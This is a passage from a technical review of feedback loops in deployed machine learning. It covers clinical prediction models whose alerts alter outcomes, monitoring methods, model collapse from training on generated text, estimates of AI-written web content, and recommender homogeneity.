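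$$P = \sup_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, d(z_i, z_i^f),$$

the average distance $d$ that the most powerful available change would move people. The investigator chooses which data to include, such as purchases or hours spent watching a certain kind of video, and how to measure distance.

Nobody can test every possible change, but measuring the effect of one sets a lower limit on $P$, since $P$ is the largest effect of any change. If 40 of every 100 searches end with a click on the top result, a 42% loss of those clicks affects about 17 searches in 100, so the search engine's power over this outcome is at least 0.17. The Mexican trial gives a much smaller lower limit for credit cards. For a bank that charges 45% and could charge 15%, the 2.5-point change in defaults means a power of at least 0.025. The true value could be higher if individual changes cancel out in the average.

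Hardt and colleagues prove that if performative power is small and the loss function is well behaved, a model trained on past data does nearly as well after deployment as the best possible model. A team with good evidence of low power can therefore spend less effort looking for loops. But the evidence has to put an upper limit on power, which a single weak experiment can't do. In Hardt and colleagues' economic model, power is greatest for a monopoly that tailors its decisions to each person, and it falls to zero when two companies offer perfect substitutes. Real competitors are rarely perfect substitutes, so this result is a rough guide at best.

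High power does not show that a company is using it or that anyone has come to harm. Estimating the effect on a whole population from effects on individual users also requires assuming that what one person sees doesn't influence another, so contamination is a problem here too.

### Which factors to track

A team can't run an experiment on every part of its environment, so it has to decide what to measure first. *FairSense* offers a way to choose by simulating how a system and its environment might affect each other. It runs the simulation many times, varying both the design choices and the uncertain facts about the environment, and calculates how much of the variation in long-run unfairness each factor explains. The paper applies this method to lending, policing, and a score that warns US doctors about patients' risk of opioid addiction.

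| Simulation | Strongest factor overall | Share of variation | Strongest factor in the environment | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | The bank's rule for choosing its cut-offs | 77% | How far a default lowers a credit score | 1.4% |
| Opioid risk | Type of model | 97% | How a score changes later hospital visits | 0.6% |
| Policing | Share of crime discovered outside the hotspots | 69% | The same | 69% |

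In the lending and opioid simulations, the developers' choices mattered far more than the environment. In policing, the share of crime that police discover outside the predicted hotspots mattered most, and a higher share made the allocation of patrols fairer. The discovery rate inside the hotspots ranked second by a wide margin, at about 5%, and a higher rate made the allocation less fair. This fits the urn model, in which the feedback loop runs away because places without patrols produce no records.

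The ranking depends heavily on what the developers allowed to vary. The policing simulation used one type of model and a fixed number of 50 hotspots, so only the environment could explain the differences. The discovery rate ranged from 20% to 50% outside the hotspots but only from 80% to 100% inside them, and a factor with a wider range can explain more. The developers did not check the results against real deployments. They argue that this would mean running a system in every possible configuration on real people, which would be ethically questionable.

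The simulation is still useful for deciding where to spend a monitoring budget. A police force could estimate the discovery rate outside its hotspots by dividing the number of incidents it has recorded there by the number estimated from a victim survey. If the survey estimate is 400 burglaries and the police have recorded 100, the rate is 25%. If the rate falls to 15% over the following year, the forecast is learning from less complete data about those areas, even if its measured accuracy has not changed.

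## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

When police send patrols to an area because of a crime forecast, the resulting crime records tend to match the forecast. But when doctors act on a correct warning about a patient and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and 100 of 1,000 patients would develop it without early treatment. The model flags 180 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents 40 of the 80 cases.

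| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 of 180 | 40 of 180 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 of 820 | 20 of 820 |
| Share of flagged patients who fall ill | 44% | 22% |
| Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases that the model flagged) | 80% | 67% |
| All sepsis cases | 100 | 60 |

The model gives every patient the same score in both columns, but its measured performance is much worse in the second. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate. If treatment prevented all 80 cases, only the 20 that the model missed would remain, and its measured sensitivity would be zero.

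### What retraining would teach the model

A model retrained on the second column learns that patients like the 180 have a 22% risk of sepsis. That is correct for patients who get early treatment, but doctors use the score to decide who should get it. If the hospital flags everyone with a risk above 30%, the new model flags no patients like these, and doctors stop treating them early. All 100 cases then return in the next batch of data, and retraining restores the alert, the same cycle as in the school example. This assumes that all 180 patients have the same risk; a real model would stop flagging some and keep flagging others.

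Keeping the old records slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If the hospital retrains on the initial data plus every later batch of 1,000 patients, the estimated risk falls to 33% after the first batch and just under 30% after the second. The alert stops for the third batch, then returns, and stops again for the sixth and ninth. In each of those three batches, 40 people develop sepsis that treatment would have prevented.

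A 2015 pneumonia model by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows the same mistake in real records. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), estimated how much damage retraining could do. Using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, they simulated doctors acting on a model's predictions, and varied how often the doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. They set each model's alert threshold to catch 90% of cases and measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it did not flag.

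A model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. If a model's specificity fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, staff would get 360 false alarms instead of 180 for every 900 patients who would have been fine.

Models in the simulation also performed worse because of other models' effects. In a second scenario, hospitals first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and developers then used the resulting records to build a new model that predicted death. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. In a third, hospitals used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A team that keeps origin labels only for its own model would miss both effects, so a hospital needs a shared log of which models influenced each patient's care.

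Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they recommend that developers simulate their updating plan at each hospital before using it there. The simulation depends on guesses about how doctors will respond, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know this in advance.

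### False alarms that come true

Some treatment decisions can make a wrong prediction come true. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and doctors therefore provide only comfort care, the patient may die as a result. The prediction then appears correct in the records.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this loop using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. When the model failed to predict a death, the record stayed the same, because the team assumed the patient would have died despite treatment. The team then updated the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to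 aim for the same false positive rate (the share of survivors wrongly predicted to die), usually 20%.

With full trust, the false positive rate on untouched test records kept rising. A logistic regression model's AUC (here the chance that a random patient who dies gets a higher predicted risk than a random survivor) stayed stable through 50 updates, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. The loop left the ranking roughly intact but moved the cut-off, so the model wrongly predicted death for more and more survivors.

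Without the loop, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) did much better with yearly updates than when it was frozen after the first two years of data, but the frozen model did better once the loop was present. Models updated on all the records, including the initial data, deteriorated least, while refitting on only the previous year was among the worst options. Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended using the previous year's data alone because that adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system.

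The loop was much weaker when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. Letting their trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose protected one type of model but not the random forest. The random forest's threshold rose so quickly that the model made fewer false positives on the old training records. The doctors judged it on those records, so they trusted it more.

Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst case. With a false positive rate of 20% and full trust in the predictions, 18% of all patients would die because of a wrong prediction, in addition to the 10% who would have died anyway. A hospital would notice this without a statistical test. The danger is more realistic when trust is low, or when it affects a small group of patients whose deaths don't surprise anyone.

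They also propose testing for the loop by comparing the model's sensitivity before and after deployment. Suppose a model catches 70 of 100 deaths and wrongly flags 180 patients who would have survived. If all 180 then die, the model appears to have caught 250 of 280 deaths, and its sensitivity rises from 70% to 89%. In most of their runs, 20 to 60 new patients were enough to detect the loop. The test needed 440 for a model with a 5% false positive rate and 1,000 training records, but that model had barely deteriorated by then. With only 100 training records and a 20% false positive rate, the test needed 30 patients, but the rate had already reached 46%.

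For the sepsis model, a hospital would have to look for a fall in measured performance instead. With 1,000 patients before deployment and 1,000 after, the drop in sensitivity from 80% to 67% would narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The drop from 44% to 22% in the share of flagged patients who become ill would easily be significant. But both figures could also fall because the model really had got worse.

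Once a team has found the loop that Adam and colleagues simulated, updating the model without any of the patients it had flagged is a crude repair that works surprisingly well. In the simulations, it came closest to the result of removing exactly the false labels. Dropping only the flagged patients the model was least confident about did worse than dropping positive cases at random.

### Harmful and still accurate

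A rise in a model's accuracy can be a worse sign than a fall. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) argues this using an imagined hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

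In a hypothetical example, a hospital used to treat all its patients, 100 of each kind. With treatment, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, the slow group does just as well, but only 20 of the fast group survive. After deployment, 20 more people die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It rises because the patients predicted to do badly now do even worse, which widens the gap between the two groups' survival rates.

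By contrast, the sepsis model's AUC, calculated only from whether it flags a patient, falls from 0.84 to 0.76 while the hospital prevents 40 cases. A manager who judged models by their accuracy would therefore withdraw this useful model and keep the harmful one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that, in a simplified setting with two kinds of patient, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on who gets the treatment and what the hospital did before.

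| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The sepsis model belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy model in the last. Real hospitals often fit neither row, because doctors were already treating some patients and not others. The table also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, so it could be misleading if that mix changes for reasons unrelated to the model. The table is a good reminder to record the old treatment policy before deployment, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as conclusive.

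Their second result concerns calibration, which means that of the patients given a 40% risk, for example, 40% fall ill. If a model is calibrated on the historical data and still calibrated after deployment, then in this setting deploying it has made no difference to patients. Either doctors treat each kind of patient as before, or they have changed a treatment that has no effect. In the sepsis example, many monitoring teams would have reported a success if the 44% prediction had stayed correct, but it would have meant that doctors were ignoring the alerts or that the treatment didn't work.

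Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor treatments and patient outcomes first, and accuracy second. In the sepsis example, measured sensitivity is 67% whether the alerts are preventing illness or the model has got worse, but hospitals could use patient outcomes to tell the two apart. If the alerts are preventing illness, total cases fall from 100 to 60, and the rate among unflagged patients stays at 2.4%. If the treatment does nothing and the model has got worse, so that it catches only 67 of 100 cases, the total stays at 100 and the rate among unflagged patients rises to 4%.

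A fall in total cases could still have another cause, such as better hygiene on the wards. The strongest evidence would come from a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors or wards access to the model, with the rest serving as a version of the holdout groups described earlier.

### Separating the model from the treatment

A hospital may still need to know whether the model itself is deteriorating. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to find out. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days of discharge. Doctors see the prediction and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days. The model estimates each patient's risk of returning both with and without the appointment.

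The sepsis model, by contrast, gives a single risk and doesn't specify the treatment. A version with two risks would predict 44% without early treatment and 22% with it. The 40 cases among 180 treated patients would then match its prediction, and no alarm would be needed.

Patients who got no appointment are a biased sample for checking the no-appointment predictions, because doctors don't choose them at random. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people as likely to return. Of these, 600 are sicker, with a 60% risk of returning if they get no appointment, and 400 are milder cases with a 20% risk. If nobody got an appointment, 440 of them would return, or 44%. But doctors book appointments for 90% of the sicker patients and half of the milder ones. That leaves 60 sicker and 200 milder patients without an appointment, of whom 36 and 40 return. The observed rate is 76 out of 260, or 29%, although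 the model is as good as before.

The weighting that lenders can use for random approvals also works here. The sicker patients had a 10% chance of going without an appointment, so each one who did counts ten times, and each milder patient who went without one counts twice. That gives the correct total of 360 + 80 = 440 returns. If doctors had booked appointments for all of the sicker patients, there would be none left to weight. This becomes more likely the more accurate a model is and the more closely doctors follow it.

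Feng and colleagues build this correction into a CUSUM, the running total described earlier. For flagged patients and the option of no appointment, the total is

$$C_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sum_{i=\tau}^{t} \left( c - \frac{u_i\, y_i}{p_i} \right),$$

where $c$ is the lowest acceptable rate of return among flagged patients, $u_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ got no appointment, $y_i$ is 1 if the patient returned, and $p_i$ is the chance of getting no appointment. The maximum covers every possible starting date for the problem. If $c$ is 42% and the true rate drops from 44% to 34%, the total grows by an average of 0.08 per flagged patient until it sets off the alarm. The full test also tracks patients who got appointments and patients whom the model did not flag.

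A second strategy keeps a separate total for each subgroup chosen in advance, such as an age group. The third tracks overconfidence, meaning predictions that are closer to 0% or 100% than the true risk. For each patient it adds

$$s_i\,(f_i - y_i) - \delta,$$

where $f_i$ is the predicted risk under the option the patient actually got, $s_i$ is 1 if that risk is above 50% and −1 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the tolerated error. With a tolerance of two points, a group with a predicted risk of 20% and a true risk of 30% adds 0.08 per patient on average. Because each patient is compared only with the prediction for the option chosen, no weights are necessary.

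| What the hospital tracks | What it needs if it assigns appointments at random | What it needs if doctors decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the flags, all patients | A real chance of either option for every kind of patient | The same, records of everything that guides doctors' choices, and a preliminary phase to learn those choices |
| Accuracy of the flags, by subgroup | As above, plus a minimum standard for each subgroup | As above, plus a minimum standard for each subgroup |
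| Overconfidence | Nothing further | Records of everything that guides doctors' choices |

The requirement for complete records is the weakest point, because no test on the data can confirm that the records are complete. If a doctor books an appointment because a patient looks frail, and nobody records that reason, the correction will be wrong.

Feng and colleagues compared the speed of these tests in 12 simulated settings. In each, the true risks changed abruptly at the 500th patient, by 10 or 20 percentage points, for everyone or for a subgroup. The uncorrected check was the fastest when the change affected everyone, but only because the doctors' choices had already lowered its figures before the change. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the corrected tests, the one for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change, by the widest margin when the change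 was small or affected few patients. Which of the other two did better depended on how widespread the change was.

Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, because more patients got one than when doctors decided. But it slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments, because it left fewer of them to learn from. It made little difference to the overconfidence test. Feng and colleagues conclude that tracking overconfidence in ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. Using ordinary records also avoids the need for random assignment, which a hospital could hardly use for suspected sepsis because some patients would go untreated.

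The simulation may favor the winning test, which is designed to detect overconfidence, because the simulated change pulled the true risks towards 50% and so made the model overconfident. On the other hand, the team set the alarm limits in a way that increased the sensitivity of the other two tests. An alarm about overconfidence is also harder to interpret, because the model may have been badly calibrated for some small group from the start.

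None of the corrections covers every way a prediction can affect the records. For instance, emergency doctors may be more willing to readmit a patient the model rated high-risk. The readmission then partly reflects the prediction, and weighting by treatment can't remove that effect.

### What hospitals do in practice

There is little published evidence of routine monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends when the software goes live, because the sample is small and a hospital may monitor a system without describing it in a research paper. Even if some hospitals do monitor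 their systems, others can't copy methods that go unreported.

Hospitals looking for a proven method will also find little guidance. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, call the evidence on specific methods sparse and heterogeneous. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists basic unanswered questions, including which measurements should trigger action and how to check calibration when outcomes arrive late or for few patients.

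Evidence on patient outcomes, which van Amsterdam and colleagues consider most important, is rarer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde searched only one trial registry and one publication database, so the search may have missed some trials.

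In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) finds that hospitals and developers do not always clearly assign responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. The cases include the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product that predicted sepsis poorly in a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model can score poorly after deployment because it transfers badly to new hospitals or because doctors are successfully acting on its predictions. They don't claim that doctors' actions explain the Epic result, and the accuracy figures alone can't show whether they do.

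Hospitals do react when a change is obvious. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed at several hospitals, and one temporarily switched its alerts off, according to ACP Internist. That drift had an external cause, and staff could see it in the alerts. In the sepsis example, the model flags 180 patients both before and after doctors start to act on its predictions, so staff would not be able to detect the change from the number of alerts.

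## Systems trained on their own outputs or on their users' reactions

A sepsis alert changes a hospital's data through the doctors who act on it. The outputs of a model that tags photos or writes text can enter its training data more directly, because people post them online and developers later collect them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that Google researchers watermarked their translation system's output because they were worried about this. Online services also train their systems on users' clicks and ratings, which depend on what the services showed people.

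### A model that labels its own training data

Taori and Hashimoto study this loop with the following procedure. Developers first train a photo-tagging model on photos that people tagged by hand. In each round, people tag $m$ new photos and the current model tags another $k$. The developers add both sets to the old data and train a new model on all of it. Taori and Hashimoto then compare a statistic, such as the share of health workers tagged as nurses, between the model's tags and the human tags.

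The effect on that figure depends on what the model does when it is unsure. Suppose two thirds of the health workers are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the photos shows which is which. A model that always picks the likelier tag calls everyone a nurse. It is right 67% of the time, and its tags push the share of nurses in the data towards 100%. A model that picks tags at random, in the proportions it saw in training, is right only 56% of the time, but it distorts the next data set less because the share of nurses stays at two thirds.

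Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "consistently calibrated" if the model's outputs have nearly the same bias as its training data. (For the hospital models, calibration meant that predicted risks matched outcomes.) Let $\delta$ be the largest gap the method allows. If the data already overstate the share of nurses by $b$, the model's tags overstate it by at most $b + \delta$. New human tags don't overstate it at all, so a new batch overstates it by at most $\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta)$. The data stop getting worse when this equals $b$, which happens at $b = k\delta/m$. Adding the model's own error $\delta$ gives the limit that Taori and Hashimoto prove for any number of rounds:

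$$\text{growth in bias} \;\le\; \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

If the model tags half of the new photos, the limit is $2\delta$, and if it tags 80%, the limit is $5\delta$. If people stop tagging, there is no limit. The proof assumes that $\delta$ doesn't grow as the data grow, and that the model doesn't influence which photos people take.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit on three tasks. In the first, half of the pictures showed dogs and half showed nine other kinds of object. The team began with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 per round. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Like the lender's scorecard, the model became more accurate because it had more data.

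The second task was to describe photos of people doing things such as cooking. In activities with a clear female majority, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model labelled 90% as female. With a gap of 20 points, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it does not constrain the result. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% as female when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. In activities with a male majority, its labels became more male.

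For the third task, GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI) completed sentences and supplied 80% of the new text. The result depended on how the team generated the text. Nucleus sampling, which draws each next word at random from the likelier ones, was fairly stable. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto explain that beam search isn't guaranteed to be well calibrated. They had also estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too low.

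With beam search, the share of texts that a separate classifier rated as toxic fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. The share among the human texts was 23%, so the model was moving further away from the data it was supposed to imitate, even though the drop in toxicity looks like an improvement.

A team can estimate $\delta$ before release by running the model on human-labelled examples it has never seen and comparing the two shares. The team also needs to know $m$ and $k$, which is easy if every record has an origin label and hard if the data come from the open web.

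### Model collapse

Language models can also lose variety when they learn from machine-made text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Early on, the models lose information about rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

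Rare cases can disappear even when the model is perfect. Suppose one document in 1,000 is in a rare dialect, and a perfect model of the collection writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them is in the dialect. If so, a model trained only on the new documents can't learn the dialect, and neither can any later model trained only on its predecessor's output. If the dialect made up 1% of the documents, the chance of losing it in one generation would be only about 1 in 23,000. Real models also add errors, because they are too simple for the data or because the training method is imperfect.

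Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write a data set of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. They scored every generation on the same human-written test text. When they kept none of the original data, the models got worse, though they still learned part of the task. When every generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, the scores got only slightly worse. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the models in the second experiment also trained for twice as long. The team generated text with beam search, which was the unstable method in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, so other methods might have done less harm.

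Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that most experiments that train models on their own outputs discard the old data in every generation, whereas on the real web new text accumulates alongside the old. They trained small language models on short children's stories, and in each generation either replaced the data with the model's own stories or added the new stories to the old ones. The error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

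More data alone doesn't explain the difference. In a control experiment, the team replaced the old stories with increasingly large sets of machine-made ones, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the "real" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about the full variety of human writing.

They also worked out a simple case exactly, in which each generation fits a linear model to data that include the previous generation's outputs. Let $E$ be the error of the first model, which saw only real data. After $n$ generations, the error is

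$$E \times n \ \text{ if the data are replaced, and } \ E \times \left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \ \text{ if they accumulate.}$$

With accumulation, the squared error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times $E$. This is because generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its noise enters the squared error with a weight of $1/i^2$. After ten generations, the error is 10 times $E$ with replacement and 1.55 times $E$ with accumulation. It would have been a tenth of $E$ if all ten batches had contained real outcomes. Accumulation keeps the error bounded here, but the nine batches of model-generated data still leave the model less accurate than it would be with the first batch alone.

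Accumulation didn't fully protect the image models either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, on photos of faces. Its error kept rising even when all the old photos stayed in the data, although much more slowly than without them. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

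Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same chart as showing no collapse because the error had stopped rising.

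Schaeffer and colleagues predict that the general performance of future models will not decline severely, since developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. They expect models to lose rare cases, though they can't say how many or how fast. Two of the four authors also worked on the accumulation paper, so those two had already taken a side in the debate they are assessing. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that a model trained on as much text as the web holds would take trillions of generations to collapse to a single output. That figure does not apply to rare cases, which can vanish in one generation, as the dialect example shows.

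Theoretical papers published since then agree that models collapse when machine-made data completely replace real data, but disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under full replacement in its model, and argues that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues from current evidence that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough. Taori and Hashimoto's formula suggests that both could be right. If people supply 1% of the new labels, the growth in bias has a limit, but that limit is 100 times $\delta$.

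Other results depend on the set-up. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), by contrast, concludes that synthetic data don't cause collapse by themselves. In the networks it studies, where models learn from one another, a model collapses only if its data can be traced back to a model with no stable source. A model can safely learn entirely from another model's output if that other model has a stable source. This makes it important for a monitor to record both whether a machine produced a text and which system it was.

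There is little direct evidence about released models. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, calls the published evidence "mixed" as of mid-2026. Outsiders would struggle to isolate the effect of machine-made text, because each new model also differs from the last in size, training method and filters.

Both camps take the loss of rare cases seriously. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it most harms communities that are marginalised or have few resources, whose material is already scarce in the data. An average score can easily miss this loss.

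An AI system's outputs can also affect its later answers without any retraining, and keeping the original training data doesn't protect against this. Many assistants search for documents before they answer, and some of those documents may be ones they wrote earlier. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a language model's answers collapse when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. A company that freezes its model therefore still has to monitor what enters the search index.

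### How much of the web is machine-made

Developers who collect text from the web have no origin labels and must estimate the share of machine-made text with detectors, which make mistakes. Let $q$ be the share of texts that a detector flags, $f$ the share of human texts that it flags by mistake, and $s$ the share of machine-made texts that it catches. The true share is then

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

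If a detector flags 12% of a batch, wrongly flags 1% of human texts and catches 60% of machine-made ones, the true share of machine-made texts is 0.11/0.59, or about 19%. Running the detector on texts from before the first chatbots shows how often it wrongly flags human writing.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

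| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites with the fewest important links | 27.5% |
| Sites with the most important links | 11.6% |

The correction matters because detectors work better on some texts than on others. One of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used caught only 15% of the machine-made texts in a multilingual test, so they used it only on pages with some English.

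The Pew Research Center got a much lower figure from the same archive. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors but reported the uncorrected share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues criticise that approach, though the threefold gap may also be because the two teams distinguished light from heavy AI editing differently. A company that tracks this share over time should keep the detector and its threshold fixed, or recalculate the old figures whenever it changes either.

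For a feedback loop, the share of machine-made text among *new* pages matters most. Bestvater and colleagues estimate that it is over a third for pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, a share of one third would give a limit of 1.5 times $\delta$. This is only a rough guide, because many different models wrote those pages, and only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. According to Pew Research Center, the dated pages are not a random selection. Developers also filter what they collect, so a company's training data may not match the web. A developer who prefers well-linked sites will probably collect less machine-made text.

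A high share of machine-made text in training data isn't harmful in itself. Some developers use such text on purpose, and *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for language models that uses nothing else. The share measures how much of the data could carry a model's errors back into training, but a team has to check separately whether it does.

### Sealed tests and variety

Shumailov and colleagues could see their models get worse because they scored every generation on the original human text. Later generations produced more of the text that was easy for the first model to predict, so scores on newly collected text could have improved, as they did in Khritankov's housing simulation, where estimates and prices converged.

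A developer can do the same with a sealed test set, a collection of human-made examples kept out of all training data. The developer has to search the training data for copies and paraphrases of these examples, because test questions tend to leak onto the web. Staff also shouldn't use the set to choose between versions of a model. If they try 50 versions and keep the one with the best score, part of its lead is luck, and the score no longer measures how well the model does on new human text.

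The test set needs a separate part for rare cases. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about rare topics, and a model's error rate on those 20 doubles from 10% to 20%. That adds two wrong answers, which would be easy to miss. In a separate set of 500 questions about rare topics, the same increase would add 50.

Language and facts also change, so a developer should add a new sealed set every year or so and keep the old ones. People have to write each new set under supervision, because a detector can't prove that a person wrote a particular text. Detector errors are manageable in an estimate for millions of pages, but they can be disastrous in a judgement about a single page. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, whose organisers put the 2026 winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using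 AI, and the matter was unresolved at the time of their paper.

A model's answers can become more alike while its test scores stay high, so a team should also measure the variety of its outputs. It can give each version the same prompts and settings, collect the same number of answers, and compute the effective number of categories described earlier. The categories should include minor features, since the face generator stopped producing glasses while its faces still varied by gender. Simple counts also help, as when quotation marks revealed the beam-search loop in GPT-2. On web pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in 2026. A rise like that in a training set is an easy-to-measure warning that one model's style is spreading, although people may also be picking up the habit.

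### What a recommender never sees

A recommender is a program that chooses which songs, films or products to show each user. It learns from clicks, which are selective labels because people can click only on what it has shown them. Suppose songs X and Y are equally good, and 30% of the people shown either one click on it. If the recommender shows X to 900 people and Y to 100, it records 270 clicks on X and 30 on Y. A program that learns from the raw counts will rate X as nine times as popular and show it even more. If the service recorded how many people it showed each song to, it can divide the clicks by that number, much as police can correct for patrol time, and get 30% for both songs.

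Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user chose one item based on their tastes and the item's place in the list. To be chosen, an item in tenth place had to appeal to a user about six times as much as the item in first place. They compared four common types of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that had access to every user's true tastes.

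They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two people choose 50 items each and have 10 in common, the result is 10/90, or 11%. With 25 in common, it is 25/75, or 33%. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the team looked only at the overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

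When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike for a while and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When they were retrained every round, the excess overlap kept growing for all four common types of recommender, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had moved closest to another user's, a pattern that an average over all users would hide.

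Two of the recommenders made users about equally alike, but one spread choices much more unequally across items. A service should therefore track both the overlap between users and the concentration of choices on a few items. It won't have an ideal recommender to compare with, so it needs a holdout group or data from before the system was introduced.

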